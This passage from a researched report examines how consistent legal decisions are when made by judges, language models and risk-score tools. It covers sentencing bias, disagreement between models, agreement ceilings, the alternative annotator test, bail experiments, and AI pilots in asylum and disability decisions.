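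Most of the models in *LLMs on Trial* were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering. They were also poor at the task, missing the real sentence by an average of 65 months. Hu and colleagues found little sign in their sample that better models would be less sensitive to irrelevant facts. Newer models were not substantially less biased, a reasoning model from DeepSeek was not significantly fairer than the others, and models whose sentences were closer to the real ones tended to have more biases. The last result makes sense if the real sentences contain the same biases.

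No human figure is directly comparable to the 15%. Partridge and Eldridge gave their altered and unaltered reports to different judges. This method can show the average effect of a fact but not how many decisions it changes. Researchers can compare people and models on the average effect, such as how many months a defendant's sex adds to or takes off the sentence.

### Choosing or updating the model

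Two models can each be highly consistent and still give opposite answers. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with five AI systems and 158,388 pieces of advice. The researchers asked whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. Of two models from 2025, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

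Two runs of GPT-5 would never disagree on this question, and two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 would disagree at most about 7% of the time. But a run of GPT-5 and a run of Claude Opus 4.1 would disagree 96% of the time, slightly more than the 87-point gap between the strictest and most lenient New York immigration judges in Fischman's data. These two systems are the extremes among five, though, and the question is partly about values, which lawyers disagree about too.

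On the 500 questions in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's appeals, any two models disagreed 21% to 30% of the time, so changing the model probably affected more answers than running the same model again. The models also tended to be unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24, though that is about twice as many as chance would produce. A question that one model answers inconsistently may therefore look settled to someone using another.

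Language models can also agree with one another more than people do, as Arbel and Hoffman found in *Generative Gap Filling* (August 2026). They removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88%. Some of the difference in agreement follows from accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 88% of the time must give the same answer at least 76% of the time, whereas two lawyers who are each right 59% of the time could agree as little as 18% of the time.

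Arbel and Hoffman checked whether the models were only repeating what contracts usually contain. When they rewrote other terms to favour the opposite side, the models' predictions changed accordingly. But the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. Models that share an expectation can therefore all make the same mistake, although these models still did better than every human group on the unusual terms.

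An agency that uses one model for everyone avoids inconsistency between models until it replaces that model with a newer version. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme warn that they cannot guarantee their results will be reproducible, because companies change their models out of public view. In Yagubyan's tests, GPT-4o-mini and its newer relative GPT-4.1-mini agreed on only 76% of tasks, with a kappa of 0.51. If the models disagreed as often on legal files as on those closely matched tasks, a similar update would change about a quarter of the results.

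A software update changes the decision-maker for everyone on the same day, whereas the immigration courts changed more slowly in 2025 and 2026, as judges left and new ones arrived. If the agency keeps the old version, it can run both versions on the same past files and count how many results change, which no court can do with judges who have left.

### Are language models too unstable to judge?

Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They object to a "reliability gap", in which small changes to the prompt or the system can reverse a result. In a paper that Arbel and Hoffman cite, Jonathan Choi similarly finds that models' legal judgments are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt, the way researchers process the output, and the choice of model.

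The evidence for such sensitivity is strong, but whether it disqualifies the models depends on what they would replace. On the choice-of-law question, GPT-5 was much more consistent than the judges. On questions that divide judges, models from late 2024 sometimes contradicted themselves, but a judge might too if they had to decide the same appeal 20 times without remembering it.

*Generative Misinterpretation* also describes an "epistemic gap" that greater consistency could not close. A model that always gave the same interpretation might still be measuring the wrong thing, such as which words tend to occur together, rather than what a legal text means to the people who use it. Grimmelmann and colleagues add that human judges reason from legal materials to a conclusion, while a model can produce the same persuasive prose without doing so. On this view, even a perfectly consistent model would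 lack the legitimacy of an ordinary, somewhat inconsistent judge.

Arbel and Hoffman designed their contract experiment partly to answer such critics. Because they knew the hidden term, they could check the models' answers against it. This check is good evidence that the models were responding to the contract's meaning and not merely producing plausible text. It is hard to repeat for asylum cases, which have no comparable record of whether an applicant would face persecution.

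If an agency without such a record has several AI systems check each other's work, the systems may agree with one another more than with human reviewers. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to predict and justify the rulings. Three senior law students graded its reasoning in 22 cases, as did GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The model graders agreed with one another, but only weakly with the students.

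The students and the graders both gave the highest average marks to answers written under an expert's step-by-step instructions, and the lowest to those written without guidance. So the graders could identify the better instructions on average, but they were a poor substitute for the students in marking individual answers. The expert's instructions did not make the predictions more accurate. GPT-5.4 matched the court in 77% of cases with them and 82% without, a difference of one case. Predicting a violation every time would also have scored 77%.

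Even the models in this study are older than the leading ones at the end of 2026, and newer models may agree better with human graders. But measuring how much models agree with each other can't show whether they agree better with humans. The European Court study revealed the problem only because law students had graded the same answers.

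## How can AI be scored when human decisions disagree?

A developer might report that an AI system agrees with judges in 90% of cases. That figure is meaningful only if we know how often judges agree with one another. If two judges would agree in 99% of the same cases, the system is much less reliable than a judge. If they would agree in only 80%, a score of 90% may be higher than any system could reach.

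### The agreement ceiling

A hypothetical large pool of judges is unanimous in half of all cases, splits 80 to 20 in another 30%, and splits evenly in the remaining 20%. A tester compares the system's answer in each case with the answer of one judge drawn at random. The system's expected score is highest if it always gives the majority's answer.

| Share of cases | How the judges split | Two random judges agree | Best possible match with a random judge |
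|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Unanimous | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 80 to 20 | 68% | 80% |
| 20% | 50 to 50 | 50% | 50% |
| All cases | | 80.4% | 84% |

When 80% of judges would decide a case one way and 20% the other, two randomly chosen judges agree 68% of the time (64% with the majority and 4% with the minority). A system that sides with the majority agrees with a randomly chosen judge 80% of the time. When judges are evenly split, either answer matches half of them.

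Over many cases, then, no system can match a randomly chosen judge more than 84% of the time. If a test reports 90%, the sample may have been small or unusually easy. The tester may also have told the system which judge decided each case, which can raise the score above 84% because some judges disagree in predictable ways.

A system that scores 84% agrees with the judges more often than they agree with one another, but it is not necessarily more accurate. It gains the extra 3.6 points by always siding with the majority, and the majority can be wrong. Suppose the unanimous decisions are all correct, but the law requires the minority's result in every 80–20 case. If the system is right in half of the evenly split cases, it is wrong in 40% of all cases. The average judge is wrong in 34%, because a fifth of the judges get each 80–20 case right.

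A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, although many researchers have treated human agreement as the upper limit on a machine's performance. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports a simulation in which two annotators, or people who label data, sorted cases into two classes with some randomness. A model then learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new cases, the annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with them averaged about 0.35. The model did better because it had learned the annotators' rule without the randomness. Both annotators followed the same rule, so they could equally represent one person deciding on two occasions. A model can lose this advantage if it lacks information that people use, as a system might if it read an asylum file but never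 heard the applicant testify.

A system looks even better when it is compared with the majority while people are compared only with one another. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI system rated 168 images. The system's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, close to the average of 0.53 between two people, but its kappa with the majority of the four was 0.73. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), an AI system's ratings of scientific figures came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two people came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. An average is an easier target than a single person's rating, so these percentages do not show that the system rated the figures better than people do. A fair test would compare each person with the average of the others, and the system with the same average.

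### Easy cases and split cases

A single score can also hide mistakes that no judge would make. Suppose a system gets a tenth of the unanimous cases wrong but follows the majority in the rest. It would agree with a randomly chosen judge 79% of the time, slightly less than the 80.4% at which another judge would. Yet in 5% of all cases it would give an answer that every judge in the pool rejects.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in a set of 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labelled each X-ray, and the majority's label served as the correct answer. Three other radiologists and several AI models then read the same X-rays. The three radiologists matched the majority's label about 95% of the time when the first five had been unanimous, but only 63% of the time when the five had split three to two, which is not much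 better than chance.

The models' weaknesses showed mainly in the unanimous cases. For one task, spotting medical devices such as tubes, Elangovan and colleagues used F1, a score that runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reader misses devices or reports ones that aren't there. In the unanimous cases, the radiologists scored 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. In the three-to-two cases, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, slightly below the models' average of 0.76. Earlier studies had averaged over all the cases and reported that AI read these X-rays as well as experts.

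Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of human agreement. An agency could do the same with legal files if several officials had decided each one. The AI's errors in unanimous cases would deserve the most attention, since the law may allow more than one result in a split case.

### Choosing a yardstick

An agency can compare a system's answers with at least five things:

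| Yardstick | What a high score means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One judge's decision | The system predicts what a judge would do | The decision includes that judge's noise |
| The majority of several judges | The system reflects the judges' shared view | Most of the judges may make the same mistake |
| An expert panel | The system agrees with specialists | Another panel might decide differently |
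| The outcome of an appeal | The system predicts the higher court | Few cases are appealed, and the court may accept either result |
| A later event | The system predicts what happens | The event may be unseen, or only part of what the law asks about |

A single judge's decision is the easiest standard to score against, because ordinary court records contain it for every case. But a high score may be weak evidence that the system reasons well. The model described earlier predicted asylum decisions with about 80% accuracy using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* treats such early predictability as a possible sign that judges are indifferent to the facts of a case. An AI system that decided claims in the same way would score well while ignoring all the evidence.

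Scoring AI against the majority decision of several judges removes some of the noise, but a small group's majority is unreliable. If a pool of judges would split 80 to 20 on a case, a random panel of three will favor the less popular result about 10% of the time.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, tried to infer accuracy from agreement without knowing the right answers. If people who are right tend to be right about the same cases, their average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their average rate of agreement. For the imaginary judges, that limit is √0.804, or about 90%. Xu and colleagues then treat the system's agreement with the majority as a minimum for its accuracy. If this minimum is above 90%, the system must be more accurate than the average judge.

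The second step assumes that, in a yes-or-no decision, the system is right at least half the time when the majority is wrong. This assumption often fails in law. A system that has learned to copy the majority is never right in those cases, yet it would pass the test with a perfect score even if it made more errors than the average judge, as in the example above. The first step is more useful. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that researchers who build an answer key from disagreeing experts should report how accurate those experts could be, given their disagreements. An agreement rate of 80% does not by itself show whether the key is sound.

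An expert panel can take more time than a busy judge, but its answer is still an opinion. Elangovan and colleagues point out that when one doctor settles a disagreement between two others, a different doctor might have settled it the other way. In the 1982 disability review, having a second, independent panel decide some of the same files would have shown how far to trust the Appeals Council.

Appeal results are a poor measure of a system that makes the first decision, though they seem more authoritative because the higher court's view is the law in that case. Nearly all disability appeals come from people who were refused, so a system scored on them would hardly ever be penalized for a wrongful award. Predicting appeal results is useful for other purposes. *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals* compares AI with human experts at this task in Brazil's federal courts. Such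 predictions help lawyers advise their clients, and may help a judge who wants to avoid being overruled.

Judging a decision by what happens afterward avoids the circularity of judging it by other decisions, but asylum, disability and sentencing differ in which outcomes can be observed. Asylum has almost no outcomes to use, since no one systematically records even what happens to applicants who are sent back.

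Later employment is a partial check on disability decisions. A refused claimant who soon holds a steady job could evidently work, but one who does not may be too ill or may not have found a job. Maestas and colleagues found that the benefits themselves discourage work, so employment is even less informative about people who were awarded them.

In sentencing, researchers can check whether offenders are arrested or convicted again. But preventing crime is only one aim of a sentence. Researchers can't tell from later events whether three years was a just punishment for a robbery, and a system that minimised reoffending might give a long sentence to someone who had committed a minor crime.

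### When outcomes are visible for only some people

Even a good outcome measure may be missing for the people who matter most to the comparison. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes this problem in bail decisions. A defendant can fail to return to court only if the judge releases them, so the records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Judges chose whom to release, so the released defendants are not a random sample.

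Suppose judges release young defendants only if a relative comes to court and promises to supervise them, but the records do not mention relatives. Few of the released defendants miss their court dates. An algorithm trained on these records would predict that young defendants in general are safe to release, and the prediction would seem accurate when checked against the same records.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) dealt with this by comparing lenient and strict bail judges in New York City, where defendants were assigned to judges more or less at random. In a simplified example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss a court date. A strict judge with a similar group releases 80, and 15 of them miss one. The strict judge has prevented three missed dates by jailing ten more people.

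The algorithm then ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, and the ten riskiest are counted as jailed. Because all 90 were released, their outcomes are known. If six of those ten missed a court date, the algorithm would have prevented six missed dates by jailing as many extra people as the strict judge did. This method doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. It also doesn't require monotonicity, the assumption that the strict judge would have jailed everyone the lenient judge did.

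The estimate mentioned earlier, that the strictest judges could have prevented 75.8% more crime, came from a comparison of this kind. "Crime" there mainly meant failing to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, later cited it as evidence that judges are systematically mistaken as well as inconsistent, releasing many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

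In this comparison, the algorithm chooses only among the defendants left after the lenient judge has jailed ten people, perhaps for reasons the algorithm could not see, so the comparison does not test the algorithm working alone. Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated that if the algorithm had ranked every defendant, it could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. For those figures, they had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved from released defendants with similar records.

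Critics of such comparisons object that judges may have aims besides preventing missed court dates. A judge might release a risky defendant to save the person's job or keep a family together, and scoring based only on missed court dates would count that as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues partly answered this by checking other outcomes, including violent crime and racial disparities in jailing, and found that the algorithm could improve on those too. They could not check aims that were not recorded. The data came from arrests between 2008 and 2013, so the results describe an older generation of both judges and algorithms.

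Economists later refined the method by plotting judges' release rates against the misconduct of the people they released, then extending the line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. This estimates the average risk of all defendants, but the estimate depends on the shape of the line beyond the most lenient real judge. Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus found a more direct check for parole in New York. Some prisoners whom the parole board refused were released when their sentences ended, so Laqueur and Copus could test their algorithm's predictions on people the board had considered unsuitable. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing the rate of arrests.

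None of these methods work for asylum, because they all need an outcome for at least some people. For disability, the usual problem is reversed, because ability to work is easier to observe among refused claimants. A researcher could start with the strictest examiners and ask which of their refused claimants an algorithm would have allowed. The results would still depend on treating work as a sign that someone was not disabled.

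### Training a model on many people's decisions

If no outcome is available, a developer can train a model to predict what the officials would decide. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a study of 29 clinicians who had diagnosed patients from scores on a personality test. He built a simple statistical model of each clinician, using only that clinician's diagnoses. Most of the models diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated.

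This is possible because a judgment combines the weight the clinician usually gives to each fact with variation from case to case that has no good reason. The model learns only the weights, so it removes the clinician's occasion noise but keeps any mistaken weights.

Training one model on many people's decisions goes further, because it also averages out the differences between them. Laqueur and Copus call this "synthetic crowdsourcing" and proposed it for California's parole hearings. Their model predicts how the parole commissioners as a group would decide a case, whichever of them hears it. A commissioner could consult the prediction before deciding, or the board could review decisions that depart from it. The approach needs only one real decision per case, so it is practical for courts that never have two judges decide the same file.

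Averaging decisions cannot remove an error that the group shares. In the earlier sentencing example, a model trained on all three judges would ideally give their average of 24 months, six fewer than the law required. Scoring the model against the judges' decisions would not reveal the error, because its sentence would match their average. If most parole commissioners were too harsh on prisoners without a lawyer, a model of the group would consistently be too harsh on them as well.

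A model trained on many judges' rulings can also miss patterns that a model trained on one judge's rulings would capture. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) trained both kinds of model on a set of 18,937 French appeal court rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors that judges may consider but does not specify how to weigh them. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as much data. The single-judge models did not predict other judges' rulings well.

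Zambrano concludes that judges have stable individual patterns, which would produce level and pattern noise rather than occasion noise. The ten-point gap probably exaggerates these patterns, because it compares the best of many small models with a general one. Mothers won 67% of the rulings, so a judge who almost always chose the mother would be easy to predict. The models also relied on facts that a language model extracted from the rulings, and a judge may describe the facts in a way that fits the result.

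Given these findings, anyone who builds a model of judges still has to choose between modeling one judge and modeling judges in general. A model of one judge would predict that judge better, but would reproduce his or her peculiarities. The general model scores worse because it treats every family alike, but it may be the better system for an agency that wants consistency.

### A test for replacing an annotator

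Researchers who use language models to label data face a similar problem, and some have proposed a formal test. The alternative annotator test, from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asks whether a model represents a group of people at least about as well as one of its own members does. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same random sample of cases, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels them too.
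2. The tester sets one person aside and, for each case, counts how many of the others agree with that person and how many agree with the model.
3. Whichever has more agreement does better on that case. If they tie, both get credit.
4. The tester compares the two totals, giving the model an allowance because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 percentage points if the people are experts, 15 if they are trained workers and 10 if they are casual online workers.
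5. If the model's shortfall is smaller than the allowance by a statistically significant margin, the model "wins" against that person.
6. The tester repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. A model that wins against at least half of them passes.

Suppose the person set aside does better on 15 of 100 cases, the model does better on 10, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the person scores 90 and the model 85. The model still wins because its five-point deficit is reliably less than the 20 points allowed for experts.

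Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some version of the instructions. Results also varied within one task, labelling images of skin lesions, where all the models tested passed on features involving colour but struggled with shape.

The test improves on a simple agreement score because it measures people and the model by the same standard. But Calderon and colleagues designed it for labelling data, and it fits adjudication badly. They prove that a model that always copies the majority gets the best possible score, so a model would score better for repeating an error that most judges make. The allowance is also hard to defend when the label decides whether someone is deported. Calderon and colleagues say that it should reflect how serious mistakes are, and that testers can require the model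 to win more often in high-stakes fields, but the test cannot determine the right figure for an asylum claim, which is a moral and legal question.

Another problem arises when most decisions go the same way. One of the ten datasets included ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their sources, and people gave the top mark 89% of the time. Mistral, a small model, passed the test on this part of the task, apparently because it too gave the top mark to nearly everything. In an immigration court with a grant rate of 5.5%, a sample of 100 claims would contain only five or six grants, and a system that refused every claim could also do well. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, but the sample would still contain only five or six grants.

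The test is also least likely to give a clear answer when judges disagree most. If the remaining judges contradict one another, it is hard to tell whether the model or the excluded judge represents them better, and the model will usually fail. Calderon and colleagues consider this useful because researchers can learn from it that the labels are unreliable. An agency considering AI because its judges are inconsistent would learn little from the failure.

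*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that no longer requires the same people to label every case. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each case, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than 10%. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 47% of the combinations passed when each model used its best instructions. The test would suit a court whose panels change from case to case, but it needs at least three independent decisions per case, and judges on a panel influence one another. Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the annotators. A model that agreed with most judges about claims from one country could therefore pass even if only the minority had read those claims correctly.

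## Do people decide more consistently with AI advice?

Courts and agencies that use AI generally leave the final decision to a person, who sees the system's output and can ignore it. This hybrid process might be expected to make decisions more alike, since everyone gets the same advice about the same case. But it does so only if people follow the advice to a similar degree. Suppose judges A and B see similar groups of low-risk defendants, and a formula recommends releasing all of them:

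| | A releases | B releases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither judge sees the advice | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Both accept it in half of the cases where they would have refused release | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Only B does so | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Both always follow it | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

In the third row, the same advice to both judges has doubled the gap between them.

Judges who override advice equally often can still disagree, just as judges with equal grant rates can. If two judges each override 20% of recommendations, they could disagree in 0% to 40% of cases, depending on how often they override the same recommendations.

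Most of the field evidence is about risk scores, formulas that predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. They are much simpler than today's AI systems, but courts have used them long enough for researchers to study how judges respond to advice.

### Some judges follow the score and others don't

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. For defendants with a low or moderate score, the default became release without a money bond, though judges could overrule it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. The rate rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its level before the reform.

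The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without monetary bail. Some judges released almost none this way, while others released more than 70%. These figures compare individual judges, which most studies of risk scores do not. But Stevenson and Doleac don't give the range before 2011, so the reform may have widened or narrowed it. Differences between counties' defendants may also explain part of the range.

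Alex Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky to isolate the effect of the recommendation. The state had used scores since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, so only the recommendations were new. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. This is compatible with the small rise in the overall release rate because the increase is relative and limited to those cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from some of the blame if a defendant they release commits a crime.

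That study measured average effects. Albright's earlier paper on Kentucky (2019), cited in *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, looked at who benefited from the lenient default. Judges in counties with a larger white population followed the default more. Judges also overrode it more often for Black defendants with a moderate score than for similar white defendants, so defendants with the same recommendation got different results.

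Virginia adopted a risk score for sentencing statewide in its 2003 fiscal year. It was meant to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders who were least likely to reoffend, so that judges could give them probation or a shorter jail term instead of the sentence in the state's guidelines. The median judge did this for about 40% of the offenders identified by the score. The strictest judges did it for around 20% and the most lenient for almost 70%. Some of the strict judges may have had few alternatives to jail in their area, but rates of lighter sentencing were also low in many of the most populous counties.

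In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) tested whether the risk score affected sentences by comparing offenders just on either side of the cutoff for leniency, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those who just qualified for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Overall incarceration did not change, because sentences for people with high scores rose. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

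Some of the overrides in Virginia followed a pattern that many judges shared. Young people got high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed the score completely, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. If every judge overrode the score for young defendants, they could still agree with one another in every case, and their overrides would reflect a shared view of what sentences are for that the formula doesn't reflect.

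Stevenson and Doleac repeated the cutoff comparison for each judge and found that some judges responded to the score much more than their colleagues did. In those judges' courts, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew after Virginia adopted the score, though it did not change detectably in the state as a whole. The score therefore introduced a new source of difference, because an offender's sentence could depend on whether the judge took the score seriously. Stevenson and Doleac did not measure whether the total variation between judges rose or fell.

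### Overriding equally often, but not equally well

A judge who overrides the advice can correct an error or introduce one. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to distinguish the two in a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges saw a score and a recommendation. They compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with an estimate of the rate if the judge had released the same number of people in order of their scores. Because the number was the same, a judge did not look worse just for being more lenient.

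Judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. These estimates extrapolate from released defendants to those whom judges detained, but several methods of extrapolation gave similar results.

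The better and weaker judges overrode the score about equally often, for defendants who looked alike in the records. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Even with the score in front of them, the weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a different defendant in one of their cases had been arrested for a serious violent crime, which is a form of occasion noise.

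Angelova and colleagues measured how much judges differ in accuracy, not how often two judges would disagree about a defendant. But if two judges override equally often and one is much more accurate, they must be overriding some different cases. An agency that tracked only override rates would miss that difference.

How closely judges follow advice can also change over time. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so the extra detentions did little for public safety.

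### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial of a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court officials there, called commissioners, decide at a first hearing whether an arrested person must pay cash bail or can sign a "signature bond", a promise to return that requires no payment up front. Staff calculated scores for every case from the person's age, current charge and criminal history, but gave the commissioner a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even.

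Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year and found little overall effect on decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used slightly updated data from the same cases. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time when they had not seen it and 75.5% when they had.

This increase of 5.6 percentage points does not show that commissioners agreed more with one another. Applying the formula 2p(1 − p) separately to cases with each recommendation gives a maximum disagreement rate of about 34% without the printout and 31% with it. The minimum is zero with or without the printout, so disagreement could have fallen or risen.

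In an interim report on the trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) found that cases with the printout "varied less in bail types and amounts" than the others. They called the change strong and statistically significant. But this measures variation between different people's bail, some of which is justified, rather than noise, so it doesn't show that decisions became more consistent. A county that set bail at $500 for everyone would have no variation of this kind, even if the amount was wrong for many of them.

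The reduced spread is also hard to see in the data that Imai and colleagues used. Both groups had 705 signature bonds. The group without the printout had 132 small cash bonds and 106 large ones, and the group with it had 130 and 113. Greiner and colleagues included later arrests of the same people, and the reduced spread may have come from those cases or from exact dollar amounts. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) do not repeat the finding when they summarize the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

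Danser and colleagues found that the printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% got one without it. But the printout had no significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without.

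Random assignment also let Ben-Michael and colleagues compare accuracy, even though nobody knows how people who had to post cash bail would have behaved without it. The two groups should contain the same number of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond, say G in every 1,000. If 550 of these people got a signature bond in one group and 560 in the other, then commissioners needlessly demanded cash from G − 550 people in the first group and G − 560 in the second. The difference is 10 people, whatever G is. The number who got a signature bond and then misbehaved is known for both groups, so the researchers could also calculate the difference in total errors.

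By this measure, the printout did not make commissioners more accurate. Following its recommendation every time would have removed all disagreement between commissioners, but it would have caused more errors than leaving the decision to them, mostly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it. A language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested as a replacement also did worse.

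By contrast, most judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied would have done better to follow the algorithm. One likely reason for the difference is that the Dane County score predicted poorly. Danser and colleagues found that people scored as high risk for missing court did so only modestly more often than people scored as low risk. They also estimate that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people, so even a better score might have had little effect on crime or missed court dates.

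*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. It also finds substantial gaps in knowledge about how judges respond to advice and how their responses vary. Sentencing guidelines, while they were binding, did more to bring judges' average sentences closer together.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

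Language models can help officials without recommending a decision. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested two such tools with asylum caseworkers in 2024. One summarised interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages, and the other searched the ministry's guidance on conditions in applicants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with the summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case.

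Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 26 users who answered a survey about the remaining summaries, about six (23%) were not fully confident in them. The 9% matters more for a wider rollout because, without the specialists' checks, those summaries would have reached caseworkers. Checking every summary would also use up some of the time saved. The pilots used ChatGPT-4, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

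The Home Office compared decisions made with and without the summaries, but it did not measure their consistency. Reviewers checked the quality of a sample from each group and upheld a similar share. For claimants of the most common nationality, outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups. Neither comparison shows whether two caseworkers would have decided the same claim the same way. The summaries could have made some caseworkers more generous and others stricter without changing the average outcome.

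The pilot was also too small to detect moderate changes in the average grant rate. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. If about half of all claims succeeded, a difference in grant rates of less than about 11 percentage points would not have been statistically significant, and the comparison for one nationality used even fewer cases. None of the caseworkers the Home Office interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people may not notice when they are influenced.

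Accounts of what happened next conflict, partly because they concern different tools. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, says the search tool is now available to all asylum decision-makers. But the government said in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, that the summarisation tool "has not yet been rolled out operationally". The answer cites the 2025 evaluation, so it came after the pilots. In June 2026, Open Rights Group (2026) was still calling for public consultation before "any future deployment" of AI in the asylum system. Most likely, the search tool is in general use and the summarisation tool had not gone beyond the pilots when the government answered.

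### Software that checks disability decisions

The US Social Security Administration has software called Insight that reads the text of hearing decisions and flags possible errors. For example, it can flag a decision in which the judge found that a claimant cannot stand for long but also said the claimant could do a job that requires standing. The agency's IMAGEN tool helps staff find the relevant medical evidence in a long file.

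Insight mainly checks whether a decision contradicts itself or breaks a rule, so two opposite decisions can both pass, as they can at the Appeals Council. It could therefore reduce the number of cases that come back on appeal without narrowing the gap between a judge who allows 91% of claims and one who allows 21%. A tool that finds evidence could do more to reduce such differences, since some judges may disagree only because one of them missed a page. There seems to be no public estimate of how either tool has affected differences between judges.

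### How one summary can mislead everyone

A tool that selects evidence can also lead people to make the same mistake. Suppose each asylum file contains one fact that decides the claim, such as a second arrest that the applicant mentions on page 38 of the transcript. Caseworkers who read the whole transcript each miss the fact in a random 10% of files. The tool's summary omits it in 9% of files, and caseworkers who read only the summary all miss it in those same files.

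| | Everyone reads the transcript | Everyone relies on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker misses the fact | 10% | 9% |
| Two caseworkers disagree | 18% | 0% |
| Both miss the fact | 1% | 9% |

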